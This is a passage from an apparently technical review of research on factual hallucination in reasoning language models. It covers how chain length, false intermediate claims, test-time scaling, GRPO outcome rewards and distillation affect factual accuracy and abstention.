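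The standard for encoding is easier to meet than the standard for recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model produces it once with a long passage as a cue, but it counts as a recall failure if the model misses any one of four questions. The model can produce many of these "lost" facts when the question is asked in the right direction. The passages, whose median length is 100 words, may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. The 95% to 98% figure is therefore a generous estimate, and it applies only to facts prominent enough for Wikipedia.

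In a summary of *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that future gains in accuracy may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of stored knowledge. Hu and colleagues' maths study is consistent with this, since missing knowledge explained only about a tenth of the wrong answers.

### Right answers that thinking overturns

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as directly recalled if the model knows it without thinking, even if the model loses it when thinking is on. Their categories therefore capture what thinking recovers but not what it spoils. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted both, using TriviaQA and five sizes of Qwen3:

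| Model | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.94 points |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.32 points |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 points |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 3.70 points |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 3.95 points |

Thinking helped every model on balance. At 8 billion parameters, it corrected about one in four wrong answers but made about one in seven right answers wrong. The average improvement was 4 points, while nearly five times that share of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

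Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A model that is unsure of a fact may answer differently on two runs in the same mode, and the comparison used one prediction per mode. Running each model twice without thinking would have shown how often answers change by chance. Chance affects the net gain much less, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right mostly cancel out.

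Chains that overturned a right answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused". The researchers conclude that the model frequently had the fact available and that its own reasoning led it to abandon the fact. The failures in the RFC audit were similar, except that the model's early belief there was false. Phrases of doubt are also common in chains that reach a right answer, so their presence doesn't show that doubt caused the error.

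### Training a model to search its memory

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a good chain derives the answer step by step. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether these models are also good at using a chain to recall facts learned in training. When they forced three open models to leave the chain empty, recall fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA, while a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than a point.

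Ma and Hewitt then added the words "think step-by-step" to the prompt. Recall rose by an average of 0.8 points across four models, including GPT-5.2, but mathematics scores fell slightly in three of the four. Ma and Hewitt infer that the models already do their best reasoning in mathematics but not in recall. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the recall gains are small and GPT-5.2 improved in mathematics by about as much as in recall.

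Training produced larger gains. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions to train gpt-oss-20b. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer answer containing the right one earned 0.5, and anything else earned nothing, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The content of the chain had no direct effect on the reward. To measure recall, they had another model extract a single answer from each reply and checked it against the accepted answers:

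| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The SimpleQA gain is not statistically significant. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6% under a stricter, exact-match measure, but much of the increase probably came from the model learning to give short answers in the expected form. Its score on mathematics problems also rose, from 80.9% to 83.9%, so the training may have improved something more general than recall.

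Training the model to imitate 40,000 of its own successful chains raised TriviaQA recall only to 63.8%, so most of the improvement came from letting the model practise and rewarding the results. Training it on answers alone, with a stock phrase in place of a chain, left recall at about 26%, far below the 45.2% it scored with an empty chain before training. That drop may be due more to the training settings, of which Ma and Hewitt tried three, than to the lack of a chain.

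The trained model's chains on TriviaQA were only slightly longer than the original model's, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and Ma and Hewitt saw no improvement in the reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then fabricated the claim that the author was "Abdul Hamid", supposedly a Pakistani writer. It restated this claim as a check and gave the name as its answer. The trained model's chain contained only the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling.

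Another question was which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant. The original model answered South Africa. The trained model's reasoning mentioned Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, and included the claim that Mexico's largest hydroelectric plant was called Chautla, but its final answer, Mexico, was correct.

### Chains with false facts and their answers

Gekhman and colleagues checked how often the two occur together. They used the lists of facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains, with 100 chains for each of the 2,000 questions. A separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, judged each fact without seeing the rest of the chain. They called a chain clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was incorrect. They left out chains that had no facts or had facts the checker could not settle.

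| Test | Right answers in clean chains | Right answers in hallucinated chains |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These lists exclude statements that answer the question, so a wrong answer is not itself counted as a false fact.

Some labels may be wrong because the checker was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. An obscure but true statement could therefore cause a chain to be labelled "hallucinated", and obscure statements are more common in chains about obscure subjects. The researchers checked by hand ten facts labelled correct and ten labelled incorrect, and all twenty labels were right. However, ten correct results out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to about one in four for each label.

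A more serious problem is that hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. Imagine two questions, with 100 chains each, in which false facts do no harm whatever:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, with or without a false fact | 90% | 10% |
| Chains with a false fact | 20 | 80 |

If we pool the 200 chains, 74% of the clean ones end in a right answer, compared with 26% of the hallucinated ones. This 48-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions in each group.

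Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They kept only questions with at least ten chains of each kind, and dropped those that the model always or never answered correctly. They then plotted each question's accuracy in hallucinated chains against its accuracy in clean chains. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a diagonal with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the lines passed through the origin, a question with 50% accuracy in clean chains would have 42% or 43% in hallucinated ones.

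That difference is much smaller than in the pooled figures, and part of it may be a statistical artefact. Accuracy in clean chains is an estimate, sometimes from as few as ten chains, and random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. If false facts did no harm and the true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the slope would be about 0.83 with ten clean chains per question and about 0.96 with fifty, rather than 1. The reported slopes are hard to interpret without knowing how many chains were used for each point.

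### Why the comparison does not establish a cause

Comparing chains for the same question controls for question difficulty, but the chains can still differ in other ways. For example, in some attempts at the Voss question, the model might confuse her with another architect and get her graduation date, first building and birth year wrong. Correcting the graduation date alone would not fix the birth year, because the confusion caused both errors.

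A chain can also contain a false fact and a wrong answer because the wrong answer led to the false fact, the reverse of what the explanation assumes. A model may settle on 1881 first and then invent a biography to support it, as in step 4 of the bridge example.

Chains with more facts are also more likely to contain a false one. If each fact independently has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false fact is 27% in a chain of three and 65% in a chain of ten. If the model lists more facts when its recall is poor, chains with many facts will end in wrong answers more often even if the false facts don't affect the answer.

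*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes an unsupported premise from its later reuse. Gekhman and colleagues recorded unsupported premises but did not trace their reuse. To show that false facts cause wrong answers, they would have had to change a true fact in a list to a false one, keep everything else the same and have the model answer again. They could have done this with their priming experiment, but it compared lists of facts with filler, not true lists with false ones.

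In chemistry, *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted statements in models' chains about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. For a model called Chem-R, this had almost no effect on the probability of the original answer, about as little as replacing words with synonyms. Across models and tasks, corrupting the chain changed 1% to 11% of answers, while corrupting the description of the molecule in the question changed 16% to 78%. The chain still had some influence, since replacing all of it changed about 30% of the answers that had been right.

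In those tasks, the model could go back to the molecule in the question and ignore its own false statement. A closed-book question contains no such information, which is one reason to expect false facts to do more harm in recall.

According to the paper's abstract, hallucinated intermediate facts make a hallucinated answer more likely. In a later blog post, *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) make the more cautious claim that priming "might be fragile", and the evidence supports this version.

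### Choosing chains by their facts

A false intermediate fact could indicate that an answer is more likely to be wrong, even if it doesn't cause the error. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that writes many reasoning chains and keeps only some of them. For each question, they calculated the share of right answers among all the chains, among those that stated any facts, and among those whose stated facts were all correct. They averaged these shares over the questions that had chains in all three groups, 975 from SimpleQA-Verified and 961 from EntityQuestions.

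| Chains kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA-Verified, keeping only reasoning chains that contained factual statements, true or not, accounted for 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained. Requiring those statements to be true accounted for the other 1.1. On EntityQuestions, the two steps contributed 1.5 and 1.4 points.

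These averages are also a better guide than the slopes to how much a false fact matters for a given question. If half of the chains with facts contained a false one, a gain of 1.1 or 1.4 points would mean that chains without a false fact were right about 2 or 3 points more often than chains with one. If only a fifth did, the difference would be about 6 or 7 points. Both estimates are far below the pooled gaps of 15 and 39 points, so most of each gap must reflect differences between questions. However, the averages include questions that the model always or never gets right, where a false fact could make no difference.

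In the priming experiment, adding facts to the prompt improved the answers, which independently supports the claim that stating facts helps. The evidence for a further gain when those facts are true is only correlational. Checking every intermediate fact with a web search is also an impractical way to answer questions, because a system that can do this could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues see more promise in using such checks during training, with step-level rewards for chains whose facts are correct.

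## Whether longer chains cause more errors

A false claim in the chain probably lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's chance of answering any one question correctly by only a few percentage points. But a long chain can contain dozens of claims, and the small risk from each could add up.

### The compounding formula

The simple formula for errors in a chain of n steps also works for n claims. If each has the same independent chance e of being false, and one false claim ruins the answer, the chance of a sound chain is

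(1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a chain of 50 claims has about an 8% chance of containing no errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and others, 2023). The version it describes counts tokens instead of claims. If 1% of tokens were wrong, fewer than one in 20,000 texts of 1,000 tokens would be free of errors, yet reasoning models routinely solve problems with longer chains.

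The formula is too strict because an answer seldom depends on every claim, and models correct some of their errors. Let u be the share of claims that matter to the answer and r the share of errors that the model corrects. The chance becomes

(1 − e · u · (1 − r))ⁿ

With u = 20% and r = 50%, the chance of a sound chain of 50 claims rises from 8% to about 78%. These values are only illustrative, but the result depends strongly on both quantities, which the simple formula leaves out. The adjusted probability still falls towards zero as the chain grows, reaching 37% at 200 claims. Like the original, the adjusted formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that extra steps bring no benefit.

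### Clustered errors and uneven risks

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model makes no false claims on half of all questions and gets 10% of its claims wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 5%, but because the false claims are concentrated in fewer chains, about half of its 50-claim chains contain none, compared with 8% if errors were independent.

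Errors can also cluster within a chain. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that after one serious mistake, the later text tends to agree with it. The invented biography in the bridge example is a second false claim of this kind, but it does little further damage because the wrong birth year has already made the answer wrong.

Errors can be more frequent than the formula predicts if earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured a similar effect in older language models, whose excess errors from continuing their own text grew with the length of that text. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeated a simple task many times in one output. Accuracy dropped sharply, usually between 10 and 300 positions, instead of declining at the steady exponential rate that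 independent errors would give. These outputs were far shorter than the models' context limits. The researchers explain the drop with a model in which an error at one position affects accuracy at the others, although they did not derive it from how transformers work.

The error rate also varies from token to token. Arbuzov and colleagues separate a small number k of key tokens, such as those that state facts or express logical relations, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. They propose

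P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and all others. They expect e_non to approach zero as the text grows, and k to grow more slowly than n. If k were the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens would have only 100 key tokens. With a 1% error rate on each, 37% of such texts would be correct, which the original formula gives for texts of just 100 tokens.

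The researchers acknowledge that they have not fitted this model to data. Part of their evidence also counts against slow growth in k. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, and the decline is still exponential, only slower. The model is least reassuring for factual recall, because a chain that lists 50 facts has at least 50 key tokens.

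### Steps that make a problem easier

Extra steps can also help. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that a model tends to solve a question only if its chain exceeds a certain number of tokens, which varies by question. Below that threshold, a longer chain raises accuracy.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, combine this benefit with accumulating errors. In their model, each of the N steps in a chain requires the right sub-question and the right answer to it. Accuracy is then proportional to

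[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]ᴺ

where σ is the chance of posing the wrong sub-question and E the chance of answering it wrongly. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each one easier and so lowers E, but it also raises N. Accuracy first rises with the number of steps and then falls.

To test this, the researchers trained small models of an early type, GPT-2, to add up series of numbers in a set number of steps. Accuracy followed the predicted curve, and problems with more additions needed more steps. They give these figures for problems with 24 additions, to which the last column adds the constant error rate per step that would produce each accuracy:

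| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% | 1.6% |

The error rate per step (last column) doubles as the steps get smaller, so smaller steps are not safer here. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, a 24-step chain would be right 82% of the time, so compounding alone does not explain the drop to 68%. The rate may rise because the model copies out the remaining numbers at every step, which fills a long chain with similar sums that are easy to confuse.

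The researchers also had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varying length to each of a set of hard competition problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters but at only 4 for the one with 72 billion. For the largest model, the longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than those of the best length. Chance probably inflates this gap, because the researchers picked the best length by looking at the results, and with 60 solutions spread over many lengths, one length is likely to do well by luck.

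*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) criticises Wu and colleagues' specific assumptions about how errors increase with difficulty. It treats each step as a choice among possible answers, with an error rate that follows a power law in the number of possible answers. This model, too, often has a best number of steps, but if the number of possible answers per step is below a threshold, reasoning only does harm.

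Both models concern problems that can be split into smaller ones. Recalling a person's birth year is not such a problem, so any benefit from a longer chain there must come from better recall. Performance can also decline in very long chains without any false claims, since Gekhman and colleagues saw a decline even with meaningless filler.

### Long chains and hard questions

A long chain may contain more false claims simply because it contains more claims. It is more worrying if each claim is also more likely to be false. In the RFC audit, the failed chains of the first type had 43% more claims than the successful ones, but the share of false claims was almost 19 times as high, so the number of claims explains very little of the difference in false claims.

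Wrong answers tend to follow longer chains. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found this for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in mathematics, and *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports the same pattern. But hard questions make a model both write more and fail more often. The survey by Hu and colleagues also cites evidence that chain length often depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on how much computation it needs.

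Comparing several chains for the same question controls for difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* did this for AIME, a mathematics competition, by rescaling lengths so that the shortest chain for each problem counted as 0 and the longest as 1. Accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell for all three model families. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest chain for a maths problem was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one, and the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate, depending on the model and test.

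Even these comparisons do not show that length causes errors. A model normally stops once it settles on an answer, so an attempt that gets stuck runs longer than one that finds the solution quickly. In that case the difficulty causes the length, and cutting the chain short would not correct the answer. A better test is to vary the length experimentally and see how the answers to the same questions change.

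### Raising the budget on factual questions

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, tested 14 reasoning models without access to search. It used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up, and all 824 from FRAMES. Most FRAMES questions combine several facts. One example is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

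The researchers varied the length of the chain in whichever way each model allowed. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have settings for reasoning effort, while Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a target number of reasoning tokens. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the researchers used budget forcing, which adds "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop.

The researchers told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer over 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped it for these two. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and disagreed with human graders in 2 of 300 cases.

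Longer reasoning brought little or no consistent gain in accuracy for most models. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but gained nothing more at high effort, although their chains more than doubled in length.

GPT-5 answered 41.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly at low effort. If all its failures came from a constant risk of error per token, the compounding formula predicts that a chain eight times as long would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Even if accuracy stays flat, longer reasoning could still cause some errors while helping the model recall facts it would otherwise miss.

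The share of questions with false answers often rose as chains grew longer. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their chains grew to more than eight times their original length. It rose by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini, whose chains grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points on SimpleQA for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 points for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters, whose chains grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens.

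### More attempts at an answer

False answers can increase because a model gets more of its attempts wrong or because it attempts more questions. As Zhao and colleagues put it in a formula,

P(wrong answer) = P(the model answers) × P(wrong, given that it answers)

Most of the change came from the first factor. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, 95.0% of its new false answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. The two models that improved did so mainly by abstaining more. Abstentions replaced 93.1% of the false answers that Grok-3 mini stopped giving and 88.8% of those that the DeepSeek model stopped giving.

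The other 5% of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers replaced right ones. The model's false answers rose by 25 percentage points, so at least 1.25% of all questions went from right to wrong. Ma and Hewitt measured this model's accuracy on SimpleQA at 3.5%, so longer reasoning may have turned a sizeable share of its few right answers into wrong ones, while adding enough new right answers to keep accuracy roughly level. Some of these changes are probably due to chance.

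A longer chain can accumulate false claims and turn an abstention into a false answer, as happened with a question about the computer scientist John Mylopoulos. Asked when he became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society, gpt-oss-20b at low effort considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then said that it did not know. At high effort, it claimed that the society named its first fellows in 2001, which ruled out the correct answer, 1993. It then settled on 2005, supported it with supposed memories of a CV and an official list, and gave it as the answer.

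Zhao and colleagues also ran four models with a prompt that didn't ask them to abstain when unsure. The models answered far more questions under this prompt, and over 90% of Qwen3-8B's replies were wrong. Because there were few abstentions left for longer reasoning to replace with guesses, it could add many wrong answers only by changing correct ones. Accuracy for GPT-5 and o3-mini hardly changed with longer reasoning, which is further evidence that length mainly affected whether the models answered.

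Turning reasoning on has a different effect from extending it. The next table gives SimpleQA results without reasoning, or with GPT-5's minimal setting, and then with a chain of roughly 200 to 600 tokens. The last two columns follow from the published figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 55% → 26% |
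| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 92% → 91% |

With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of false answers rose 19 points, entirely because it answered more often. The share of its attempts that were wrong fell slightly. Reasoning more than doubled GPT-5's accuracy and made it more reliable when it answered. Both Qwen models declined far more questions with reasoning and so gave fewer false answers, but their accuracy hardly changed.

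Running several separate chains also uses more computation, without lengthening any chain. When the researchers took the most common of 15 replies instead of a single reply, false answers fell in all five models they tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the reduction again came from abstention. However, this doesn't prove that length caused the errors in the main experiment, because voting itself favours abstention. When a model guesses a different year each time, "I don't know" is often its most common reply.

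### When a larger budget improves accuracy

Gemini 2.5 was the main exception to the flat accuracy results. On SimpleQA, both versions gained over 6 points as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing further at 2,048. With the smallest budget, the models often had to stop before they finished reasoning.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked who would have been Britain's prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, it worked out only her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have been ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. On FRAMES, when the model stopped giving a false answer after the same increase in budget, it gave the right answer 71.5% of the time and otherwise abstained.

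Incomplete reasoning may also explain most of the gain in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025), which appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on reasoning chains from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They tested the 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions that require several facts, with budgets from 256 to 8,192 tokens. If a model tried to stop too early, they added "Wait", and if it reached the limit, they made it answer.

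Accuracy rose as the token budget increased to 2,048, then levelled off. The original training chains averaged about 1,400 tokens, and a second set, written using facts from a database, averaged about 930. A budget of 256 or 512 tokens would have cut off most chains of these lengths, while a budget of 4,096 would mostly have added text after the model was ready to answer. The early gain therefore shows that letting a model finish improves accuracy, and the plateau agrees with the results of Zhao and colleagues for longer chains. The accuracy measure does not distinguish false answers from abstentions, so the two studies cannot be compared on how often models answered falsely rather than abstained.

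Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas found larger gains from sampling several answers and counting a question as solved if any of them was right. The published version, *Follow the Path*, gives this result more prominence and reports an improvement of 6 to 14 points over models without the special training. This helps less when the user doesn't know which answer is right. In the earlier version, majority-vote accuracy peaked at two samples and then declined. Even that peak is doubtful because the researchers counted ties as correct, so one right answer out of two was enough.

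Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the plateau. A model without search can draw only on the question and on what it learned in training. If A is the correct answer, p̂ the trained model, R̂ its final reply and c the question, then

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However long the chain, the reply cannot contain more information about the answer than the model already has. If the model knows nothing about a birthday, for example, no amount of reasoning makes its guess better than one in 365. The theorem puts a ceiling on accuracy but does not predict that longer chains will lower it, and it says nothing about how often a model will choose to guess.

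To test this account, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same even with almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and false answers rose by over 10 percentage points. Longer chains helped when the model could use them to find new evidence, but otherwise mostly gave it more chances to reason its way to a guess.

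## How reinforcement learning and distillation change factual errors

A model that can't recall a birth year may guess one or decline to give one, and training strongly influences which it does. Developers train reasoning models mainly by distillation from a stronger model's chains and by reinforcement learning, and neither method checks the claims inside a chain. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chains, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually an outcome reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else.

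### One reward for a whole chain

A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of chains for the same question, and each chain earns a reward R. Every token in a chain then gets the same advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

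Suppose a model writes eight chains about how old Ida Voss was when her bridge opened, and two of them reach the right answer, 41. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Number of chains | What the chain does | Answer | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses the birth year 1871, which is right | 41 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Invents a biography that gives the year 1871 | 41 | +1.73 |
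| 5 | Guesses a wrong birth year | 31 or another wrong age | −0.58 |
| 1 | Says that it does not know the birth year | None | −0.58 |

Training encourages the invented biography as much as the correct subtraction that follows it. In the wrong chains, it discourages the architect's correct name as much as the wrong birth year. It also discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a false age. This credit problem arises because an outcome reward does not identify which parts of a chain deserve credit or blame.

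Over many chains, some of these effects cancel out. If the invented biography also appeared in three of the wrong chains, its advantages would add up to zero (1.73 − 3 × 0.58, apart from rounding). GRPO encourages a step only if it is more common in right chains than in wrong ones for the same question. A fabricated claim that usually leads to a wrong answer should therefore become rarer. But training does not systematically discourage a fabricated claim that has no effect on the answer, and it may make one more common if it often accompanies a lucky guess.

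A chain's length also affects the penalty on its false claims. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) sets out a version of GRPO that divides each chain's contribution to the training objective by the number of tokens in the chain. If the advantage is the same, each token of a false claim in a wrong chain of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong chain of 100.

Distillation has a different credit problem. It raises the probability of every token in the teacher's chain, so the student learns the fabricated steps along with the sound ones. Even a chain with no errors can train the student to state facts it doesn't know, such as Voss's birth year when only the teacher can recall it.

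### Six pairs of models

Li and Ng argue that reasoning models state more falsehoods because of outcome rewards. The version of their paper at the NeurIPS 2025 conference has a blunter title, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They compared six ordinary models with six reasoning models:

- DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1
- Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B
- Qwen2.5-Instruct, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of the same sizes
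- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size

The reasoning models did worse on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA, a Chinese test with 450 questions. For TruthfulQA and HalluQA, another model judged whether each answer was truthful. For HaluEval, the model being tested had to pick the correct answer to each question from two candidates.

The last four of the six reasoning models learned only by imitation. The claim about reinforcement learning therefore depends on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Li and Ng also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which were not among the six pairs, and there the result was the opposite:

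| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

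The HaluEval scores of the small distilled models are probably a poor measure of their knowledge. Random guessing between two answers would score 50%, so a model could score 11.6% only by systematically preferring the false answer or by often failing to give a readable one. Unreadable answers seem the more likely cause, because the prompt required the final answer between a pair of markers, and a reply without them may have been counted as wrong. If at least half of the model's readable answers were right, at most about 23% of its replies were readable.

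Li and Ng ran every model at a temperature of 1.0, which may have contributed. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and a long chain has many points where an odd choice could derail the reasoning. The distilled Qwen model scored 84.3% on grade-school maths in the same comparison, so it could produce usable answers to other kinds of question. The ordinary Qwen and Llama models also scored below 50% on HaluEval, which again suggests a problem with the format or unusually persuasive false answers.

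To find out what went wrong inside the chains, Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions by hand. DeepSeek-V3 had answered all of them correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had answered all of them incorrectly. They sorted the errors into four groups:

1. A false intermediate step led to the wrong answer. This was the cause of most errors.
2. The reasoning was right but the final answer did not match it. This was the second most common cause.
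3. The chain contained reasoning that could have led to the right answer, but the model went on and ended up with a wrong one.
4. Something else went wrong, such as an incomplete reply.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that false intermediate claims cause the errors, because the classification makes it likely from the start. If a wrong answer matches its chain, the chain must contain something wrong. The false step may not have caused the answer, since the model could already have been likely to choose the false option and then generated reasoning to support it. The sample also leaves out every question that DeepSeek-R1 got right and DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, their HaluEval scores would imply about 15 such questions in every 100, compared with 34 of the kind that Li and Ng examined.

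### Three theorems about outcome rewards

Li and Ng also offer three theorems to explain why outcome rewards would lead to hallucination. All three treat the model's output as a single unit that is either right or wrong.

The first concerns noise in training. Suppose the model gives a right answer with probability p. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer changes nothing and a right one changes the model's parameters by an amount g, called the gradient. The variance of the update is then

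p(1 − p) · ‖g‖²

Li and Ng's proof shows that when p is small, the noise is large relative to the average update. This ratio, √((1 − p)/p), rises from 1 at p = 50% to about 10 at p = 1%. Their conclusion that the variance itself is extremely high is wrong, because the variance, p(1 − p), falls from its maximum of 0.25 to about 0.01 over the same range. The relative noise makes training on very hard questions slow and erratic, but noise alone does not push a model toward false statements over true ones.

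The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. An entropy of zero means that the model puts all its probability on one output. Li and Ng argue that a model has to keep its entropy above some minimum to find answers that earn a reward, and that this randomness leads to hallucination. Their proof assumes that the model must give every untried output at least some small probability ε, which implies high entropy. This requirement is sensible while a model is still searching, but an outcome reward does not enforce it. Li and Ng note in the proof of their third theorem that the reward is highest when the model gives a right answer with certainty, which means an entropy of zero.

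In practice, entropy usually falls. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that it dropped sharply early in training across runs unless the researchers intervened. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the same fall as a consistent finding in GRPO-style training.

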